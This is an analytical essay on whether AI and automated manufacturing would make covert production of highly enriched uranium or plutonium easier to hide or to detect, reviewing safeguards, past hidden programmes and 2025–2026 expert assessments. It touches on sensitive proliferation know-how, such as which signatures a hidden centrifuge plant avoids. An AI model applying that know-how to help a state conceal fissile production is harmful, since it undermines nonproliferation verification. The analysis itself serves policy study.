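# Would AI make secret production of nuclear weapons material easier to hide or easier to find?

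## Fissile material and how secret production has been found so far

Fissile material can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. The two kinds that matter for weapons are highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and a state that has neither cannot build a bomb, even if it knows how. Making them has usually taken large plants, scarce equipment and years of work, so governments and inspectors trying to catch a secret weapons programme mostly look for where the material is made. Covert production means making fissile material at a site hidden from inspectors and other states.

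Artificial intelligence could help states hide production or help outsiders find it. A state might use it to replace scarce engineers, or to run automated workshops that make parts it would otherwise have to buy abroad. Analysts already use it to search satellite images and trade records. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe the contest as an arms race over visibility, and judge that the detectors probably still have the advantage. Whether they keep it depends partly on what detectable signs production leaves, and on how outsiders found past programmes.

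### The hardest step

Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, agrees, and describes designing and assembling the bomb as relatively simple. Uranium has different isotopes, which are variants of the element with different atomic weights. Mined uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction by itself, and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to around 90 per cent for a typical weapon. Because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical, an enrichment plant has to use their slight difference in weight to separate them, repeating a small separation many times.

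*Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a chapter from a 2005 study by the US National Academies, includes an example of how little highly enriched uranium a plant gets from natural uranium. A tonne of natural uranium contains 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. The plant in the example turns that tonne into 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which contain 3.6 kilograms of the uranium-235, and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium, which contain the other 3.5. At that rate, enough for a first bomb takes six or seven tonnes of natural uranium, nearly all of which the state then has to store as waste.

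Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but uranium fuel in a working reactor slowly turns into it. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the used fuel. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, ordinary chemistry can separate them without the laborious sorting of isotopes. But the state needs a reactor and a plant that can handle intensely radioactive fuel.

Specialists compare the routes and plan inspections using a unit called the significant quantity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear work, defines it as roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading these figures as the minimum for a weapon.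 They include an allowance for losses in manufacture, and the US Department of Energy, which assumes a different adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium.

The National Academies estimate that a state seeking ten significant quantities a year would need 40 to 80 tonnes of natural uranium annually, whether it produced plutonium or enriched uranium. It would therefore need a mine, a diverted supply or a secret import. Producing the plutonium takes a reactor that gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites can detect that heat when it is released into air or water. A centrifuge plant with the same yearly output draws about 300 kilowatts, less than an eight-hundredth as much and similar to an ordinary large commercial building. The National Academies conclude that hiding plutonium production is practically impossible and that hiding a small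 centrifuge plant is much easier.

That asymmetry mattered less when enrichment meant gaseous diffusion, an older method that required enormous plants and a lot of electricity. It became important when the gas centrifuge spread. A centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that drives the heavier isotope towards its wall, and many of them linked together can do the work of a diffusion plant with a small fraction of the electricity. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge blueprints while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment company. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant and later sold parts and drawings on the black market. Wood and colleagues write that enrichment had historically been the more obscure of the two routes, and that Khan's customers made it prominent.

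Once a state has the material, outsiders have far less to look for. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who co-wrote the centrifuge article, said in MIT News' *Explained* that assembly can happen "in an office building, underground facility, or even in a big kitchen". The National Academies are a little more cautious. They note that past weapon states used distinctive buildings for this work, largely for safety and security, and that a government that did without them would have to accept more danger to its workers. But they agree that such a government could use almost any large building, and that the radiation from finished material is detectable only within about a hundred metres. Allison and Herzog conclude that monitoring has long concentrated on fissile material because producing it is both the main constraint on a programme and the main warning of one.

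### Who looks, and what they can find

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections, measurements and cameras the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each state declares what material it has and where. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, put seals on containers, review camera footage and compare the operator's books with their own measurements. Where this system works, it does so by making early discovery likely enough to deter governments. Wood and colleagues stress that nobody designed it to stop a determined government.

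The agency schedules inspections so that a state cannot remove one significant quantity of material between visits. Moore points out that halving the significant quantity for plutonium would roughly double the number of inspections, which the underfunded agency could hardly pay for.

The method is strong at declared sites, but it has limits even there. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, took them apart, and in 1993 opened its records, sites and staff to the IAEA. Inspectors recalculated the daily output of the enrichment plant over its whole life. According to the National Academies, they matched the declared stock to within 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about 5 per cent of the total. Even with a small programme and a cooperative government, this left a margin of up to about one significant quantity. Inspectors can also learn little from this kind of accounting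 about a plant that is missing from the records.

The IAEA addresses that gap with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a state hands over more information and lets inspectors into places it has not declared as nuclear, sometimes at 24 hours' notice, to take samples and look at shipping records. In Iran, MIT News reported in 2018, inspectors had used such rights for at least 60 visits to places outside the declared programme. On 30 June 2025, by the IAEA's count, 144 of the 191 states with some kind of safeguards agreement also had a protocol in force. Even after a state signs, the agency needs time to determine whether it has hidden material. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency concluded for 2025 that all nuclear material in 75 states, including any hidden material, was in peaceful use, and it was still evaluating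 another 63 states with both a safeguards agreement and a protocol in force. Inspectors can also lose access. The IAEA (2026) stopped all field inspections in Iran in February 2026 because of the war there, and by June it had resumed them only at the Bushehr power station.

Even with a protocol, inspectors need a reason to ask for one building out of many thousands. Baker writes that these reasons come from tips volunteered by national intelligence agencies and from the IAEA's own, more limited analysis. Much of the agencies' intelligence comes from what diplomats call national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote collection. Analysts can use them to find mines, reactors and diffusion plants with some confidence, and to intercept talk about a purchase. But they cannot see inside buildings, and they often misjudge what happens in the ones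 they have found. According to the National Academies, American analysts identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese test, but underestimated its capacity and expected it to start up years later than it did.

Wiping a wall with filter paper can pick up particles whose isotopes reveal enrichment or reprocessing. The National Academies rate this method as highly likely to expose any significant operation at a suspect site, but it is much weaker when nobody knows which site to suspect. Hidden production also needs workers, and one of them talking may be enough to expose it. The chapter puts the minimum at several hundred workers, even for a state with long experience. South Africa's weapons project employed about 1,000 people in all, never more than 300 at a time, not counting thousands more in mining and enrichment work that was not secret.

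### Five states, seven discoveries

Specialists cite the cases below most often. "Hidden" means the time from the start of the work, as far as outsiders later established it, to public exposure or confirmation by inspectors. Intelligence services often knew something earlier.

| Programme | How long it stayed hidden | What brought it out | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, enrichment | About nine years, 1982 to 1991 | A defector, and inspections that the UN Security Council imposed after the Gulf War | No weapon and no significant amount of material |
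| North Korea, plutonium | About six years, from the reactor's start in 1986 to the first inspections in 1992 | Satellite images of the reactor; inspectors' samples from the reprocessing plant | Some separated plutonium |
| North Korea, enrichment | A few years up to a US accusation in 2002, then eight more before outsiders saw a plant | Intelligence on purchases; in 2010, North Korea's own display of the plant to American visitors | A plant that North Korea described as running |
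| Libya, enrichment | About eight years, 1995 to 2003 | Informants in the supply network and a seized cargo of centrifuge parts, then Libya's own disclosure | No fissile material |
| Iran, Natanz | More than 15 years for the programme, about two for the site | An Iranian opposition group in August 2002; inspections and samples in 2003 | Two centrifuge plants under construction |
| Iran, Fordow | About three years, 2006 to 2009 | Western intelligence; Iran wrote to the IAEA days before the public announcement | Unfinished, with no enrichment yet |
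| Syria, plutonium | About six years, 2001 to 2007 | Israeli and American intelligence, including photographs from inside the building | A reactor close to completion that never ran |

Routine safeguards inspections did not locate any of these hidden sites. Inspectors contributed a great deal in Iraq, North Korea and Iran, but only after someone else had pointed them to a site or a war had given them powers that no ordinary agreement contains. Kemp told MIT News that the most powerful insights into Iran's programme came from traditional intelligence, not from the IAEA. The table supports the same conclusion for other countries.

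Human sources account for a good part of these discoveries. A defector helped inspectors understand Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment, an old method that few foreign analysts expected anyone to revive. Informants inside Khan's network revealed Libya's program. The opposition group that named Natanz has never fully explained where it got its information, and a foreign intelligence service may have supplied some of it. American officials said in 2009 that they had followed Fordow for several years before announcing it, so the table gives the date of the announcement rather than the discovery.

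Satellite images have helped most in cases involving a reactor. According to the National Academies, American satellites spotted North Korea's reactor early in its construction, and in 1986 analysts used the steam over its cooling tower to confirm that it was running. For centrifuges, imagery has mostly been used to check tips. North Korea's enrichment programme is the clearest warning that imagery can miss a centrifuge plant. Wood and colleagues wrote in 2008 that traces of highly enriched uranium had reportedly been found on North Korean documents, but that no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged. Two years later, the North Koreans showed American visitors a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon, the most closely watched nuclear site in the country.

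Samples have shown that governments gave false or incomplete accounts. Plutonium particles from North Korea's reprocessing plant confirmed suspicions that the country had separated plutonium from reactor fuel, and indicated that it had done more of this than it had admitted. In Iran, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium that suggested some of the equipment had come from abroad, which helped investigators trace it to Khan.

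The seven discoveries in the table amount to fewer than seven independent tests of the system, because Khan's network, which leaked, lies behind several of them. Libya and Iran both bought from him, and North Korea dealt with him too. Iraq turned down his offer, fearing a trap, but relied on disaffected German engineers for its centrifuges. North Korea helped to build the Syrian reactor. All five states therefore depended on foreign suppliers or experts for at least part of the work, and foreign dealings are the part of a programme that outsiders are best placed to notice. The table also contains no example of a state that did everything at home.

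The National Academies call this record good, writing that in every known case American intelligence became aware of a foreign weapons effort relatively early and well before the state had a device. Allison and Herzog say that safeguards largely missed an extensive clandestine programme in Iraq, and Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. These judgements are compatible because a government can be sure that another state wants a bomb and still not know how, where or how fast it is enriching uranium. Foreign governments suspected Iraq from the late 1970s, and Israel bombed its Osiraq research reactor in 1981, yet the inspectors of 1991 found a programme more extensive than anyone had believed. With Iran, public evidence of secret enrichment work began to appear in 1995, seven years before anyone outside government named Natanz.

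Baker adds a more hopeful comparison. The older safeguards system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, whereas the stronger system that includes the Additional Protocol has no known major failure. The comparison is accurate, but the stronger system has had few tests. None of the five states in the table had a protocol in force while it was hiding the work listed there. Iraq's programme came before the protocol existed, and Iran signed one in 2003 without ratifying it. A government that means to hide a plant has an obvious reason not to sign or ratify a protocol, so the clean record among members may reflect which states join as much as how well inspectors work.

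### What Syria shows about the gaps

The Syrian case is the best evidence of how incomplete a discovery can be, and it has changed considerably since July 2026. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor at al-Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir al-Zor, in September 2007. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) describes what followed. Bashar al-Assad's government denied any undeclared nuclear work, obstructed the IAEA's investigation and cleared the site. Samples the agency took there showed that uranium had been present, but for years it made little further progress. In 2011 its board found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations.

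Assad fell in late 2024. On 17 July 2026, Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA about a previously undeclared site, and inspectors went in that August. ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that they had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, much of it in finished fuel rods. According to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), the IAEA found that the old government had also failed to declare a fuel fabrication plant. Murphy's *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed Syria had made the fuel itself, and that its director general, Rafael Grossi, called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at producing material for weapons.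 He added that nobody can judge the former government's intentions.

The reactor was found before it produced anything, but only narrowly, since Grossi described it as not far from being able to run when it was struck. The fuel lay undisturbed for almost nineteen years after the most conspicuous part of the programme became world news, although the IAEA asked questions throughout. A change of government led the agency to it, rather than any satellite, sensor or inspection. Natural uranium metal is not itself usable in a bomb, so missing it was less serious than missing an enrichment plant would have been, but metal stored behind a wall gives off even fewer signs than a centrifuge plant.

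The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assesses that three undeclared locations in Iran, at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, were part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The agency was still seeking credible explanations for them about twenty years after that work ended, even though Iran had been inspected more than almost any other country in the meantime.

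### The programmes nobody found

The table can list only programmes that came to light, so it is a poor basis for estimating detection probability, the chance that someone notices a real covert programme within a stated time. If *n* states ran covert programmes that outsiders found, and *m* ran programmes that nobody has found, the share found is *n*/(*n* + *m*). With *n* = 5, the share is 100 per cent if *m* is zero, 83 per cent if *m* is one and 50 per cent if *m* is five. Nothing in the table helps to choose between these values. Claims about "every known case" exclude undiscovered programmes by definition, and any estimate of how often states attempt covert programmes must also allow for them.

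The durations have a related bias. A programme that began in 2016 can appear in a list today only if someone exposed it within ten years. One that stays hidden for fifteen years, as Iran's did, will be missing until 2031. The list therefore tends to understate how long recent programmes stay hidden. Averaging the table's second column would give a figure that is too low, by an amount that can't be calculated from the table alone.

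There are reasons to think *m* is small, at least for programmes that reached a weapon. Secrets of this size tend to leak as people retire or defect and as governments fall, and Syria's new rulers volunteered what their predecessors had hidden. Allison and Herzog count nine states with nuclear weapons today, and none of them built an arsenal without some foreign government suspecting the programme. South Africa came closest to doing so. It built six bombs and dismantled them before its president publicly disclosed them, but it had been under suspicion since the 1970s, and in 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like its test site in the Kalahari Desert.

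This reassurance is weaker for programmes that stopped early, because a government that ran a small enrichment project for a few years and then lost interest would have had fewer workers to keep quiet and no test to prepare. It is also weaker for recent years, because there has been less time for anyone to talk. It is strongest for the large, slow, import-dependent programmes of the past, which the table already describes.

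Governments' secrecy about what they detect also distorts the record. An intelligence service that has found a plant may prefer to keep watching it, so a few governments may know well some programmes that are missing from any public list. Officials who announce a discovery have reason to credit a defector or a satellite photograph to protect a source they still need. The third column of the table gives the public version of events, which may be wrong about who knew first, particularly for Natanz and Fordow.

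The record also leaves out governments that considered a secret programme but dropped the idea because they expected to be caught. Each of these is a success for the inspectors and the intelligence services. False alarms are missing too. The most famous is the revived Iraqi nuclear programme that American officials described before the invasion of 2003, which inspectors never found because it did not exist. False alarms matter because a method that flagged every suspicious building would catch every plant in the table but raise too many false alarms to be useful.

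AI could affect the contest between hiding and finding secret production in three ways. It may favour hiding, giving a state a better chance than Iraq or Iran had of making fissile material unnoticed. It may favour finding, so that inspectors and intelligence services catch such programmes sooner and more reliably than they have so far. Or it may change little, because the gains on the two sides roughly cancel out or neither side gains much.

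## What AI and automated factories could change in production, and what they leave unchanged

A covert programme needs expertise, skilled labour, components, money, time, uranium and energy. Most of these leave a signature, a trace that an outsider could observe, such as a purchase, a building, heat or a gas. If AI or automated manufacturing (computer-controlled machine tools, robots and 3D printers) reduces how much of an input a state needs, the matching signature usually shrinks too. But physics and chemistry largely determine how much uranium a plant consumes and how much heat a reactor gives off, and better engineering can do little to change either.

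| Input | Could AI or automated manufacturing reduce it? | Effect on what outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Yes for calculation, design and fault-finding, less for skills that come from practice | Fewer specialists to recruit, at home or abroad |
| Skilled labour | Partly, as machines take over repetitive work | A smaller workforce, with fewer people who might talk |
| Bought components | Partly, if the state can make what it used to import | Fewer revealing purchases of parts, some new ones of machines and materials |
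| Money | Somewhat, though a small centrifuge plant was already cheap | Little, since outsiders rarely see a secret budget |
| Time | Yes in development; a finished plant still runs at the rate its capacity allows | Fewer years in which somebody could notice |
| Uranium | Hardly | Tonnes still go in, and nearly as many remain as waste |
| Energy | Hardly | A reactor still gives off a great deal of heat, a centrifuge plant very little |

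### What stays the same

Each tonne of natural uranium contains 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, and one significant quantity is 25 kilograms, so even a plant that recovered every atom would need about 3.5 tonnes. That is half of what the plant in the National Academies' example needs, so improving that plant could at most halve the requirement. A real plant would save much less, because each further kilogram takes more sorting as the material becomes more depleted. A state would still have to obtain and store several tonnes of uranium for each significant quantity.

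The concentrations of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste determine how much separation a plant has to do. AI might help engineers get more separation from each centrifuge, so the plant could fit in a smaller hall. The saving in electricity would hardly make the plant harder to find, because centrifuge plants already use so little.

The link is even tighter for plutonium. Splitting atoms in a reactor supplies the neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium and also releases heat, so plutonium output and heat rise together. The National Academies' estimate, scaled down in proportion, implies about 25 megawatts of heat for even one significant quantity a year. Reprocessing then dissolves the used fuel and releases gases that built up in it in the reactor. The amount of gas depends on the fuel, so it would be the same if robots ran the whole plant.

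3D printing does not change this either. The political scientist Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, notes that a building full of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as a building full of conventional ones. He credits heat with the probable discovery of Kangson, a suspected secret enrichment site in North Korea. Printing does produce less scrap, which is commonly said to help concealment, but he writes that this saving mainly concerns shaping the core of a bomb, which is not where outsiders are most likely to discover a programme. Less scrap also would not reduce the tonnes of depleted uranium that enrichment leaves behind.

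AI therefore matters much less for plutonium than for enriched uranium. The strongest signs of plutonium production come from the reactor and the fuel, and no improvement in staffing or manufacturing would remove them. Centrifuge plants leave only faint physical traces, and past centrifuge programmes were discovered largely through the people and purchases behind them. AI and automation could reduce the traces left by those people and purchases.

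### What could shrink

A state short of specialists has to train students abroad, hire foreigners or take scientists out of its universities, and any of these can attract attention. In an example from weapons development, the historian Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that an IAEA report of November 2011 and the commentary on it indicated that Iran had brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor. A government that could ask an AI system instead would have fewer such contacts to hide. But AI may also make the remaining ones easier to spot. Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, imagines in New Paradigms Forum's *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena* that algorithms will soon search the world's scientific literature for odd patterns in who works with whom, including researchers who stop publishing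 for no evident reason. If a programme needed only a handful of specialists, though, the pattern would be much harder to tell from ordinary career changes.

Purchases could fall if an automated workshop made parts that a state once had to import, but Montgomery doubts that they would disappear. A state that could not make the specialised metal powders that printers use would have to order them, and some are already under export control. Design files are easier to move than parts, but an intercepted file can reveal more about the buyer's intentions. Montgomery also cites the German parliament's technology assessment office, which found problems with large components, slow build rates, manual work before and after printing, and poor knowledge of how printed parts behave. He says there is no evidence that printing has made the spread of nuclear weapons more likely, but the study behind that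 statement and the German assessment both date from 2017, and the technology has kept improving. His point about powders is less dated, because it depends on what printers consume rather than on how good they are. Analysts might still struggle to pick out the new orders in purchasing records, since many ordinary factories buy the same things.

How much labour automation could save depends on how much a plant needs now, and estimates differ widely. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes an estimate by Kemp, the MIT nuclear engineer, that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. The National Academies thought that hidden production needed at least several hundred workers. The two figures probably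 cover different things, since Kemp is counting the people who build the enrichment plant, and a programme also has to obtain and prepare the uranium, make the parts and guard the site. If he is right, automation could replace few workers in the plant itself, and most of the saving would come in the work around it. Even so, a smaller total workforce would mean fewer possible informants.

Using AI can leave traces of its own. A company that runs a model on its own servers may notice a customer's questions about enrichment and may refuse to answer them. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run it without the developer's oversight. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) proposes monitoring transfers of data and computing equipment rather than algorithms, which it describes as practically impossible to control. That would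 be easier for data from nuclear plants, which few organisations hold, than for chips, which have many other uses.

### A barrier that was already low

All this assumes that states find centrifuges hard to build. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that most no longer do. Kemp's main evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and previously secret studies by the American and British governments. In an MIT News interview (*3 Questions*), he put the number of programmes at 21 and said he and his colleagues had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He also found that the properties of centrifuges make a secret programme enormously difficult to detect.

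Kemp's explanation is that the technology needed for a weapon has stood still while ordinary industry has improved, so tools that were state of the art in the 1950s are now commonplace. By his account, the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". He thought many or most developing countries could now match those resources.

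One implication is that AI adds little to the danger. If nearly every state could already build centrifuges, most of them do not need an AI system to explain how. Something other than technical difficulty must then explain their restraint. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but never built a weapon, and Kemp attributes such decisions mainly to the value that governments place on their economic and security ties. Detection was also hard long before AI. On this reading, the danger is real but has existed since about 1980.

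Kemp's findings also support a more worrying conclusion, that AI could help a weapons programme succeed by making up for weak organisation. He told MIT News that knowing how to run a research and development programme was still hard. He named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states that seem to have failed because of their political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. An AI system that plans experiments, tracks results and diagnoses machine failures could supply part of what they lacked. If skill and organisation are the last obstacles, even moderate help with them could make a difference where better blueprints would not.

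One or two of the 21 programmes that Kemp studied failed (between 5 and 10 per cent), so removing this obstacle would have changed few of the outcomes. But he counted only governments that decided to try, and a government that expected to fail may never have started. Allison and Herzog argue that AI could lead some of these governments to try, because states once deterred by the complexity of a bomb may come to see it as feasible. Kemp's count cannot be used to estimate how many there are. His history also does not prove that a state able to build a working centrifuge could run a plant in secret for years, because some of the countries in it developed centrifuges for civilian enrichment and had no need to hide the work.

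If states can do this alone, as he concludes, it is unclear why Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea all looked abroad. Montgomery argues that the countries that dealt with Khan had little confidence in their own industry and wanted a short cut. Those dealings were also a large part of what exposed them. The most important way for AI to favour hiding may therefore be that it could give a government the confidence to manage without foreign help, which would remove the contacts through which outsiders have usually learned of centrifuge programmes. This could happen without any change in physical limits, as long as the government trusted the AI's advice enough to act on it and kept trusting it through the failures that any development programme goes through.

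### Why states struggle to absorb new technology

Sceptics reply that instructions have never been enough, because the work also takes tacit knowledge. This is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as knowing which small fault matters. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but early builders elsewhere often failed without one of the group's former students. The Soviet Union had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the American bomb project, but still needed four years to create the industry behind its first weapon. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge of the first, but their first two tests failed.

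These examples are not equally relevant to fissile material. Livermore's failures were in bomb design, and Dennis notes that its staff had deliberately chosen novel materials and techniques. Many newcomers to enrichment, by contrast, succeeded. The best evidence that tacit knowledge matters in enrichment comes from Khan's network, which Montgomery chose as a case where the spread of technology should have worked.

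Khan sold designs, parts and advice, which is more than any AI system offers. The plans he had taken from Urenco were incomplete and inaccurate, didn't explain the designers' choices, and were for a design the company had already abandoned. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to follow them. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for simpler machines that countries developed by themselves. Khan later complained that his Iranian and Libyan customers "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Because all the customers needed the same parts, the network gave foreign intelligence services a common set of clues. The United States and Britain knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya.

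Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuge technology slowed proliferation, but North Korea fits that claim poorly. It picked a better design than Iran and Libya did and was probably making the parts at home by 2009. Montgomery answers that North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not speed up its first bomb. But he accepts that centrifuges have no doubt added to its stockpile since then.

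He generalises from the case by dividing the spread of a technology into four stages. First, a state gains access to the technology, unless export controls, sabotage or closer monitoring prevent this. Second, it starts using the technology. Third, it fits the technology into an existing programme. Fourth, other states try to contain or reverse the effects, for example through arms control or stronger norms. A technology can fail at any stage, so easy access is a poor guide to its eventual effect. Weak institutions cause much of this failure. Governments built around one ruler's personal power seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others and to succeed less often. Pakistan's plutonium and uranium teams harmed the programme by competing with each other, and hardly anyone supervised Khan.

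In *Ringing in Proliferation*, Montgomery (2005) described the newer programmes as spokes around a hub. They lacked tacit knowledge and depended on a more advanced supplier such as Pakistan, so he advised governments to concentrate on the hubs. AI could weaken this strategy if states got their advice from a model instead of a supplier. Pressure on Pakistan would then achieve less, and an informant in one network could no longer expose several programmes. The newer programmes would still need to buy whatever they could not make.

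Wilson Center's *Alexander H. Montgomery* adds that every later country took longer to develop nuclear weapons than the United States did in the Manhattan Project, and attributes this to the difficulty of moving ideas and equipment from one setting to another. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the American project had wartime priority and a vast budget, and most later programmes had neither. Many also went slowly on purpose, to stay hidden or to put off deciding whether to build a weapon. Dennis claims more modestly that a lack of tacit knowledge causes early failures and delays but rarely stops a determined state.

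### Whether general-purpose AI is different

Allison and Herzog address Montgomery's argument and think much of it does not apply to AI. His cases concern hardware, which a state had to import, install and learn to run. General-purpose AI is a commercial product that people everywhere already use at work, so a government that wanted it for a weapons programme would probably find staff who knew how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, whose drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. Nobody has to develop a special nuclear model either. Companies improve their systems at mathematics, coding and science in general to widen their market, and this also makes the systems more competent at work relevant to weapons. Allison and Herzog also expect AI to automate the transfer of tacit knowledge, which would remove the obstacle Montgomery's argument depends on.

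The first two points are persuasive, and they mostly address access, Montgomery's first stage. The Ukrainian comparison is weaker for the later stages, because drone racers had spent years flying drones, which was the skill the army needed. Someone good at using AI has practiced asking questions and checking answers, which is different from running a plant.

The third point has some historical support. Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, once worked only when one gifted technician in each laboratory ran it. Later, manufacturers built that skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy. Automated tools could likewise replace some of the skill needed for precision manufacturing. To some extent they already have, which is one reason Kemp thinks the barrier is low. But that change required a large market and years of standardisation. Nobody sells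 standard equipment for secret enrichment, so a state would have to combine general-purpose tools itself and learn their limits through its own failures.

How much AI could help depends on what kind of knowledge a programme lacks. Some knowledge described as tacit was just never written down, or is scattered through old reports and manuals. A capable model can piece much of that together, and it can suggest what to check when a machine malfunctions. It cannot supply manual skill in the same way, at least until robots take over the work. An AI system can also draw up a sound schedule, but it cannot make rival teams share their results or get an official to tell a dictator that the programme is late. The kind of government Montgomery describes may therefore use AI poorly for the same reasons it used centrifuges poorly.

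Data is another constraint. He and Degtyarev consider what three groups of industrial AI uses could do for making nuclear material. Anomaly detection learns how equipment normally behaves and warns when it starts to go wrong. Automated optimisation searches for the settings or arrangement that give the best result. Automated discovery looks for solutions nobody has thought of, as AI has done in predicting the shapes of proteins. They argue that such tools could raise output, cut costs and improve safety. But anomaly detection and optimisation must be trained on data about the machines in question, and in 2023 He and Degtyarev found that automated discovery was still at an early stage in the nuclear sciences.

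That requirement favours states that already enrich uranium. A government with a civilian plant could use its years of operating records to run a second, secret plant better. A newcomer has no records until its first machines are running, and by then it has passed the steps that stopped Libya. It could try to steal data or replace some of it with simulation, but it would still have to test the results on real equipment. Language models need less of this data than the systems He and Degtyarev had in mind, because they can reason from textbooks and general engineering. That helps most with design and fault-finding, and less with finely adjusting a working plant.

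### What the assessments of 2025 and 2026 found

The most detailed recent assessment is *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), which the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published after a year-long study sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. It combines interviews and a workshop with a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and selection favoured experts who advise or support governments.

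The report sums up the verdict on nuclear weapons in a heading, "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". Respondents thought that AI might help to improve enrichment and find faults in the process, but that scarce data and the complexity of enrichment would limit the help. They expected 3D printing and robots to bring modest gains in making non-nuclear components and some weapon parts, but were doubtful about the most specialised items. The report calls AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser", most useful to those who already have expertise and resources. It says that AI cannot produce weapons-usable material and does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a programme.

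The report's appendix is less reassuring. The experts identified trends and driving forces that include lower staffing costs, a smaller manufacturing footprint, fewer detectable waste streams and, where AI is combined with printing and robotics, shorter timelines and avoiding detection. These changes would matter most for hiding production. The two parts of the report are compatible if the main text describes the present and the appendix describes what may happen over the next five to ten years. The appendix gives no estimate of how likely or how large the changes would be.

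The report also gives two accounts of who gains. One is that AI benefits actors with existing expertise. The other is that it may matter more to countries newly seeking nuclear weapons than to established nuclear powers, which perfected their designs long ago. Together, these suggest that the gains go to states with good engineers and a broad industrial base but no weapons programme. Kemp estimates that most such states could already build centrifuges. AI would let them do so more quickly and less conspicuously.

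Several of the experts' reasons concern AI as it was when they answered. The report stresses that public models produce plausible falsehoods, which a user without expertise may not notice. Many interviewees added that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not put the answers into practice. Models have improved a great deal since then, and both points are weaker against a system that can check its own work and guide a competent engineer through a long task. The argument about hands-on skill has held up better, though Bajema and Zarka say this could change quickly once AI is combined with capable robots or begins to advance science by itself.

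Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, reached a similar conclusion about a different problem. Its *Research Update* (2026) covers people who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a civilian site, not states that make material in secret. It finds that AI could speed up existing threats more than create new ones, and that the main bottleneck is access to material, with knowledge a lesser one. This is reassuring about theft but applies poorly to a state, which gets its material by producing it and needs knowledge to do so. The findings are preliminary, and they are not fully independent of Bajema and Zarka's, because the Vienna Center co-hosted the workshops behind them.

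None of these assessments measured how much AI helps produce fissile material. Bajema and Zarka collected expert opinion, the Frontier Model Forum summarised workshops, and He and Degtyarev reasoned from other industries. Allison and Herzog, who expect the largest effect, offer a forecast. In their worst case, advanced systems rival whole teams of weapon designers within a few years, but that concerns designing the bomb more than producing the material for it.

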